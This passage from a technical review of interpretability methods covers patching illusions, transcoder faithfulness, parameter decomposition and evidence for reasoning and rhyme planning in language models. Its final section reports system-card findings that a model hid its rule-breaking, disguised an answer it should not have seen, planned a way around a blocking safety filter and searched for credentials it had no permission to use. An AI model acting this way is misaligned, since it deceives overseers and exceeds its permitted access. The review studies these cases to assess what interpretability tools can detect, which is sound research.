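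We can also patch the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0) to the second state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in h₁, which the output ignores, to change h₂, which is normally 0. The real pathway through h₃ still carries a 1, so the patch only appears to have found where the network stores x.

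Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the sentences in which Mary and John go to the shop. Earlier research on how GPT-2 keeps track of which name came first had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside that MLP to reverse the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name by 47%, while patching all of the MLP's neurons at once slightly increased that preference.

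The MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no later effect. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell from 47% to 14%. They ran a similar check on a direction in the full activation after layer 8, which feeds into all the later layers. That effect fell only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that GPT-2 on average scored the wrong name higher than the right one. They regard this second direction as a genuine success.

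Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them developed distributed alignment search, the method that found the direction in the MLP. One of their arguments is that directions that are obviously right also fail the check. In the three-value network, h₃ is the true pathway. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

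The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving that vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. With the vector rescaled, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the true direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. In a network with a single output, only one direction affects the output, so the check can't tell the two apart here, but it can in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions do.

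Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the MLP changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They often see success rates around 85% in their own work, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference, since several components may each contribute part of a signal, and three shifts of this size would together change the answer. On either interpretation, the direction isn't good evidence about how GPT-2 normally keeps track of the names.

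The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. Wu and colleagues consider a direction that can control the output to be a fact about the network, whether or not the network normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-value network, because rotating the hidden values can turn the misleading direction into the true one. But they reply that doing this in GPT-2 would require mixing the activity of separate components. The reply by Wu and colleagues is reasonable if the question is what a model can be made to do, but the failure of the whole-MLP patch matters more if the question is what the model normally computes with.

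SAE latents should be less prone to this problem than learned directions, because standard SAE training doesn't optimize latents to change the output. Testing thousands of latents and keeping the best ones for steering reintroduces some of the risk. Ablation can also run into this problem. In the three-value network, two latents with the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) reconstruct every state perfectly, since they add up to (1, 0, 1). Ablating the first when x is 1 leaves (0, −1, 1). The output changes from 1 to −1 only because h₂, which is otherwise always 0, is now −1. A sparser SAE would use the single direction (1, 0, 1), and ablating it would remove only x.

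## Whether a sparse replacement computes the same way as the model

The fourth premise says that the interactions between a network's features are its mechanism. This premise needs separate evidence even if an SAE has found the right features and later layers use every one, because different steps can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. For example, one program can sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by merging shorter sorted lists, and you can't tell from the sorted list which program produced it. A replacement for part of a model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the same outputs by the same steps as the original.

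### From copying a state to imitating a step

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a model. To find out how a latent at one layer affects a latent at the next, researchers have to trace its effect through an MLP, where that effect depends on everything else that is active. In 2024 several groups avoided this problem with transcoders, which have the same design as SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

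If transcoders replace the MLPs, a latent in one transcoder can affect a latent in a later one through a weighted sum. Suppose the first latent writes the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second reads with the weights (1, 0.5). The connection between them has strength 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so when the first latent has a value of 2, it adds 2 to the second's input.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that researchers at first underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE can describe an activation awkwardly without implying anything about how the model computed it. A transcoder implies a particular computation, which can differ from the model's even if every output is right.

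Training a transcoder to imitate a computation may still help it find the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on a model whose true features were known. The transcoders' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for SAEs. That is a clear improvement, though a direction that blended two true features equally would score about the same.

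Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with cross-layer transcoders. Models often repeat a feature at layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer has to learn it every time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the activation at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

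ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ z₁ + W₂→₃ z₂ + W₃→₃ z₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the latents that read at layers 1, 2 and 3.

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million latents for an 18-layer language model. They tested it on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token about half the time.

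To study a single prompt, they add the prediction errors back in. They also freeze the rescaling of activations and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but this is true by construction, so it is not evidence about the mechanism. They then draw a graph of how strongly the active latents influence one another. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph runs from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and from there to "DAG".

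*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such a graph first of all explains the replacement. It explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful, and matching outputs can't establish that.

### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in 5% of the data in one experiment. The transcoder now learned an extra unit of the form

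p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which responds to p and writes p. The true layer has nothing like it and treats p as it treats any other input.

The reason is sparsity. In a simplified version with only the first three entries and no negative values, the layer just copies its input. The faithful solution has one unit for each entry, and p activates all three. A transcoder could instead have a unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) that writes (1, 1, 1), plus three units like ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) that each write one entry. On p, only the first unit is active, and the output is exactly right, as it is whenever just one of the three entries is above zero. But on (1, 1, 0), which might never occur in training, the layer returns (1, 1, 0) and this transcoder returns (0.4, 0.4, 0).

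Olah found that memorization depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity. Both conditions are plausible for language models, since their training text repeats many passages. But a model may itself memorize some of these passages, in which case a transcoder unit that memorizes them would be faithful.

The Jacobian, which measures what later layers read, can also expose this kind of difference. At p, a small increase in x₁ raises only the first output of the true layer, but it raises all three outputs of the memorizing transcoder:

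| | Effect on y₁, y₂, y₃ in the layer | Effect on y₁, y₂, y₃ in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Raising x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Raising x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Raising x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The squared differences between the two Jacobians add up to 6, although the outputs at p are identical. Olah therefore tried adding this term to the transcoder's loss, a method called Jacobian matching:

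‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both matrices in full for every input would take a lot of compute, so Olah instead multiplied each by a random vector and penalized the difference between the results, which gives the right answer on average. The memorizing unit disappeared, though the units for the three entries of p remained slightly distorted.

Olah doesn't present matching the Jacobian as a full solution. A transcoder can improve the match artificially by learning units with large weights and very negative biases. These units change the Jacobian a lot but are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty. A perfect match may not even be desirable if the model is in superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons that also take part in other features, the Jacobian should contain one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones caused by interference from the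 others. A transcoder that matched all ten directions would reproduce this interference along with the feature.

Evidence from real models suggests that the mismatch is common. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, these latents accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity and for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In late layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

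The other latents were also much less reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron-like ones had a close match in a second training run, but only about 9% of the rest did.

This supports Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of latents. The remaining latents could still be useful, because superposition should blur the Jacobian when a feature is spread over many neurons. Transcoders are also far better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. In 76% of cases, the latent that best detected such a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase, while this almost never happened for neurons.

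Olah argues that transcoders are unlikely to differ much from the model's mechanism, because each one has to predict the model's real state after a single non-linear step. Similarly, if a sorting program had to match another program's memory after every operation, the two would probably have to use the same algorithm. This argument is good when each transcoder covers one layer, although the memorizing unit shows that a transcoder can still differ somewhat from the model within a single step.

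### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders weaken that argument. They still have to match the output of every layer, but they can compute a late output directly from an early activation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated this on a small network built by hand. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

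e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise, so the network needs two steps.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with eight working latents, all of which read the original inputs and none of which read from the second layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values (e, f, g and h) and the final answer (i). The resulting graph shows the intermediate values and the final answer each being computed directly from the inputs, in two separate one-step computations. In the real network, i depends on the inputs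 only through e, f, g and h. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn this second step.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For each latent, the penalty depends on the latent's value times the length of all its output directions joined into one long vector. If one latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents writing to one layer each would have a total length of 4. Once an early latent is active, letting it write to later layers therefore increases the penalty less than using separate latents for those layers.

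Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another from layer to layer in single-layer transcoders but not in the cross-layer transcoder. They considered the cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph easier to read, but acknowledged that it would be unfaithful if this mutual strengthening also happened in the model.

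The 2026 paper's evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence. When the model predicts "sell" in a list of verbs, the single-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Pushing against these latents made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent latents and suggested pure memorization.

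Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the single-layer graph could be the wrong one. The steering result makes the general verb latents more credible, but it shows only that the model can respond to them.

One natural test is to try inputs that never occurred in training. A simplified version of the shortcut computes i as the sum of four units, one for each input with the answer yes:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)

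The shortcut gives the same i as the network on all 16 possible inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network gets e = 2 and i = 1, while the shortcut gets i = 0. Jacobian matching might miss the difference, because i has the same derivatives in both versions at the input (1, −1, 1, −1).

Unusual inputs can't expose every difference in mechanism. For example, two programs can both multiply any pair of whole numbers correctly, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. This difference wouldn't matter to some researchers, who care about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an intermediate result. So a shortcut that gave the right answer on every possible input would still be a wrong account of the two-step network.

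### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing latents' contributions in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the others mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 would. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always its new value.

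In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every latent in the graph and measured how much the activity of later latents changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes, which is good but far from exact. The comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

They then made the same small changes in the original model and in the replacement for a single prompt, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a squared error of about 0.4 relative to their size. For example, these would be the figures if the original's activation moved by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6). The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model better, but the effects of the changes matched those in the original slightly less well.

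With attention frozen, one latent's direct effect on another is a fixed weighted sum in the original model too, so such tests are almost bound to confirm it. They are more informative about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing one latent weakens a second latent that in turn supports the answer. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of related latents together and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to push latents to negative values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues describe the degree of validation as "very coarse".

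Freezing attention also leaves some mechanisms out of the graph. Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, when asked to choose the year World War II ended. The graph traces this answer to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were reconstruction errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse. These limits also apply to the method's best-known results, including the evidence that Haiku plans rhymes (see *Claims that a model reasons or plans*).

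*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports another problem with graphs that connect TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. These graphs predict how latents will change but assume that the same latents will stay active. Suppose an SAE keeps only its largest latent, and two latents have scores of 5.0 and 4.9. If an intervention lowers the first score by 0.2, the SAE keeps the second latent instead. The first latent's value falls from 5.0 to 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 4.9, but the graph predicts only that the first will fall by 0.2.

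Across five pairs of public SAEs, ablating one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for about three-quarters or more of the total squared change. Li corrected the graph by applying the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the largest ones again. This reduced the median error on one Pythia-70M pair from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents don't compete to be selected, the uncorrected graph's error was only 0.075.

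But the corrected graph was worse at predicting what the model did. Li inserted the predicted latent values into the model and measured its preference for the right verb form. The average error was 0.285 with the corrected graph and 0.146 with the original one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents switch on or off, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the activation itself moves, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. The jumps are therefore largely a product of the SAE, and a graph can get better at predicting them without describing the model's mechanism more accurately. Li tested only one task and one pair of SAEs, and no transcoders.

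### Maps that do the computing themselves

All of these tests intervene on both the model and a simpler account of it, then compare the effects. Agreement is much less informative if researchers can translate between the two in any way they like. Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. They can look for that part with distributed alignment search, described earlier, which learns a linear map of the network's activations.

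In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test becomes trivial without the restriction to linear maps. Under the proof's assumptions, any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm that solves it, for changes that take their values from other inputs. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. It also assumes that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order.

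If activations differ for every input, a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself, whatever the network does. It can use the activations to identify the input, work out the value of any variable in the algorithm, and store that value in a separate coordinate. After someone changes that coordinate, the inverse map only has to return some activation that leads to the required output.

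Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, sometimes for networks that violate the last assumption. Using sentences like the one about Mary and John, they compared models with an algorithm whose intermediate variable is the order of the names. With non-linear maps, even Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect agreement at every stage of training. Linear maps approached perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained.

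Testing on new data helps, because the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it generalizes or that anyone can learn it from limited data.

Each transcoder latent reads a single weighted sum, which makes it far more restricted than these maps, so the theorem doesn't make tests of transcoders worthless. But it does show that passing an intervention test is evidence only if the method restricts how it can read the model's activations. Restricting it to directions assumes that the model represents its features as directions, as SAEs also assume. Sutter and colleagues found the close match between linear maps and the model's own progress suggestive, but said they couldn't formally justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have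 learned part of the task themselves.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach splits up the model's own weights, so there is no separate replacement to compare with the model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in a model's weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

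W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The subcomponents are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

The network that computes |x| illustrates what "needed" means. Its first step multiplies x by the weights (1, −1), which are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1). When x is 3, the two neurons receive 3 and −3, and ReLU turns the −3 into 0. Removing all or part of (0, −1) raises the second neuron's input to a value between −3 and 0, which ReLU still turns into 0. So only (1, 0) is needed for this input, and only (0, −1) is needed when x is −3.

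Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test stricter by requiring the output to stay nearly the same when an adversary removes the unneeded subcomponents by whatever amounts do the most damage. A test that only removed them all together could miss two subcomponents that cancel each other out and can be removed only as a pair.

The stricter test also rules out an extreme form of Olah's memorizing unit. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training input, each giving the right output only for that input. This would reproduce the model perfectly when only the matching set was active, but it would fail if the adversary left other sets on.

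Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were needed for an average token. With all the subcomponents in place, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When they removed random amounts of the unneeded ones, the loss rose to 2.84, which is what the model would reach if trained with 27% of its original compute.

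The results were much weaker when an adversary searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some of these combinations greatly affect the predictions.

In one case study, the model predicts a closing ">" after the text "<u, v". A graph with just 14 subcomponents produced this prediction when all the others were off, but it failed completely when an adversary could partly switch others back on. The graph that passed this stricter test was much more complex. Many published circuits have passed only something like the easier test.

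Bushnaq and colleagues also used the method to edit the model directly. They changed the direction written by one subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons, which made the model favour the surprised face ":o". Standard fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. The researchers say they deliberately chose a favourable case.

When each method used its usual training objective, the subcomponents raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder with the same number of active parts. That comparison favours the subcomponents, because only they were trained on the model's final output. When the objectives were matched, the subcomponents no longer did better on every measure.

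Splitting up the weights avoids assuming that a different architecture can imitate the model's steps, but it does assume, without proof, that a model uses different parts of its weights on different inputs. It also assumes that a subcomponent is simple if it reads from one direction, writes to one direction and is rarely needed. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of simplicity to check this against.

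It's also unclear how strong the adversary should be. If it is too weak, explanations of individual inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole model. If it is too strong, it can exploit tiny interference from inactive parts and rule out descriptions that are right for practical purposes.

Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but not the function that turns one set of values into the next. Nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone, so even a perfect decomposition of the weights would leave the neurons' non-linear steps unexplained.

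## Claims that a model reasons or plans

A label such as "Arabic script" describes the text that activates a latent. Researchers also use labels such as "reasoning", "planning" and "concealment", which describe something the model is doing. These labels need more evidence, because a latent can be active on most reasoning and still respond only to the words people tend to use when they reason.

### Latents for reasoning

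Several research groups have searched for reasoning latents by comparing each latent's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the latents this method finds. To count as a reasoning latent, a latent had to be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on phrases like "therefore" where there is no reasoning, and stay active on rewordings that preserve an argument's logic.

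They worked with 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For every text they recorded each latent's highest activity, then compared the two kinds of text using Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / standard deviation

A latent that averages 3 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, has a d of 1. If its activity followed a bell curve, it would be more active on a random reasoning text than on a random text of the other kind about 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 latents with the highest d for each combination. In their main models, the average d of these latents was 0.68 to 1.04, so a typical candidate separated the two kinds of text only moderately well.

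Next they tried to activate the candidates without any reasoning. They inserted three of the words that activated each latent most into ordinary text. Other versions of the test inserted short phrases, or the words along with their usual context. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, counting weak responses (d as low as 0.2) and using whichever version worked best for each latent. In the main models, 23% to 66% responded strongly (d of at least 0.8). On average, though, a few inserted words raised a candidate's activity about as much as real reasoning did.

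A latent that tracked reasoning might well respond to "therefore", since the word usually signals an argument, so the more interesting candidates are the latents that inserted words did not activate. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine 248 of these. For each one, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what pattern the latent responded to, texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and rewordings of arguments that normally activated the latent. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the highest activity seen on the original arguments, as did a reworded argument that produced less than 5% of that activity.

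None of the 248 latents passed. The procedure classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning, often openings like "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "We are given". In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the latents were sensitive to reasoning but lacked specificity and invariance.

This test is harsh because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so even a fairly good reasoning latent could have failed. Running the same search on latents with uncontroversial labels would show how informative a score of zero is. The study also examined latents one at a time, and Ma and colleagues accept that many latents together might represent reasoning.

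They also suggest why a sparse code might favour the typical words. Suppose an activation has a component of size 1 for the word "wait" and another of size 1 for the reasoning. The word has a single direction, but the reasoning varies from one argument to the next, so its component is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 lowers every value by 0.2 and sets any value below 0.2 to zero. The code then contains the word, at 0.8, but none of the reasoning.

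The reconstruction in this example is also poor, because it misses about half of the activation's squared length. A nearly perfect reconstruction would have to include the reasoning, but the SAE could spread it over so many latents that none could accurately be labeled a reasoning latent.

Finally, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with each of three top candidates, adding the latent at twice its highest activity. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with two of the latents and did not change with the third. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, which doesn't fit the GPQA results. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing, and such strong steering probably disrupted the model's answers in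 general. The experiment is poor evidence either way about whether these latents normally contribute to reasoning, and Ma and colleagues give it little weight.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence for planning is much stronger because it came from interventions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have generated most of this line without a rhyme in place and selected one only at the end, or it could have selected "rabbit" first and written the line to fit.

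The researchers built an influence graph with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents. They traced "rabbit" back through the graph to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. These latents represent their words in many contexts, not just in planning, so the case for planning depends on when they are active and what they do.

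When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents in Haiku itself, it wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also changed the final word by suppressing the latents for both words and adding one for "green" from another poem, but this worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a latent for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

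A good reconstruction could have shown at most that information about "rabbit" was present at the line break. Suppressing the latents showed that later computation depends on that information, which is the third premise. The wording before the rhyme also changed, which supports part of the fourth premise because it suggests that Haiku picks a word and then builds the line around it. However, the researchers pushed the latents below zero, which does more than remove their contribution, and they found such latents in only about half of the poems they studied. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show how the plan reaches later words.

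*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a suitable context first (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but this doesn't meet the second condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. A probe that predicts future words doesn't show planning either, because it would also succeed on a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

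Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models. The results are mixed.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using latents. They took the average activation at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the activation at a single token of a new poem. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check for backward planning, they hid the first line, deleted the last word of the second and had the model fill it in. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line's earlier words were already leading up to that rhyme. They concluded that this kind of planning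 is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical about the Qwen-3 models they studied. When they changed latents for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, the larger models' second lines ended with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the wording the models produced under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original wording did. This counts against backward planning, although the test may have missed a small effect. The first line and the steering were still in place when the model chose its last word, and either could have outweighed the effect of the wording.

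They did find planning over a shorter distance. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". In the largest model they traced, which has 14 billion parameters, ablating the latents for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information that can be decoded from some models but that those models don't seem to use. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, a linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took on the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer they tried. Replacing the activation at the last word of the first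 line did change the rhyme, so these two models apparently draw on that word's activation when they generate the rhyme.

The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the original rhyme was still available at the last word, so the copy at the line break could be a backup. Ma and Rui also found part of Gemma's mechanism that an influence graph with fixed attention leaves out. Five attention heads, each a separate part of a layer's attention, carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only this route produced about 90% of the full effect.

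The closest attempt to repeat Anthropic's position test, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), gave a different result. It used public cross-layer transcoders on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Suppressing one rhyme and adding another worked only right next to the word the model was about to write. Random directions also had most of their effect there, though a far weaker one, so an effect at a single position alone isn't evidence of planning.

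Jacopin then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match it. Replacing the entire activation at the line break with one from a poem with another rhyme produced that rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

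These models are far smaller than Haiku, and Jacopin chose latents by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic traced them back from a finished line. The chosen latents were inactive at the position where steering worked, so "suppressing" them only pushed the activation in a new direction. Jacopin presents the result as limiting where the finding applies rather than refuting it, which seems right. The evidence for Haiku is good, and Gemma-3-27B can also use a rhyme stored at the line break, but many models rhyme without doing so.

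### Latents as evidence in a system card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on the model's abilities and risks. It uses latents to help explain why the model sometimes broke rules during computer tasks.

In a few cases, latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" were active while earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. In one case, the model accidentally came across an answer it wasn't supposed to see. No worrying latents were active when it made the mistake, but latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This contrast makes the labels more credible. However, the model had written that its answer shouldn't look too precise, which is strong evidence of concealment even without the latents. The latents may just have responded to that text.

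Latents were more informative in another case, where a model planned a way around a safety filter that had blocked a step. Latents for secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned neither. But a second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. These latents alone therefore don't show whether a model knows it is misbehaving or thinks it is solving a problem.

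Evidence of this kind bears only on the second premise, and it assumes that premise more than it tests it. It shows that activity usually associated with concealment was present, but not that this activity led the model to conceal anything. A test like the one for reasoning latents would help, such as checking whether the same latents activate on harmless code that deletes its own temporary files.

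Some of the card's other experiments address the third premise. In one, Anthropic steered the model with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a situation where it had searched for passwords and keys it had no permission to use. Steering against the latent made the model work by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused and called the task unsafe. Later layers clearly respond to this latent, but someone who knew only its label would probably have predicted that steering towards it would increase the searching. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky act and disapproval of it.

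The card doesn't establish the fourth premise. Anthropic tried to explain how the later stages of training had changed the model's misbehaviour, but found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training too. More activity in a latent therefore didn't reliably mean more of the behaviour. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data was more useful because it found examples that rewarded very similar behaviour. Anthropic also suggests that the model searched for passwords because its wish to complete the task outweighed its sense of risk, but calls this speculation.

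### Discovery and assurance

Peng and colleagues defend a use of SAEs that needs neither the third premise nor the fourth. In their example, researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one, for instance as "mentions a protest". The researchers can then directly label which headlines mention a protest and check whether those get more clicks. They no longer need the activations for this, so it does little harm if the latent missed some of these headlines. Other researchers have used the same approach to find differences between two versions of a model, or to learn which kinds of answers human raters prefer.

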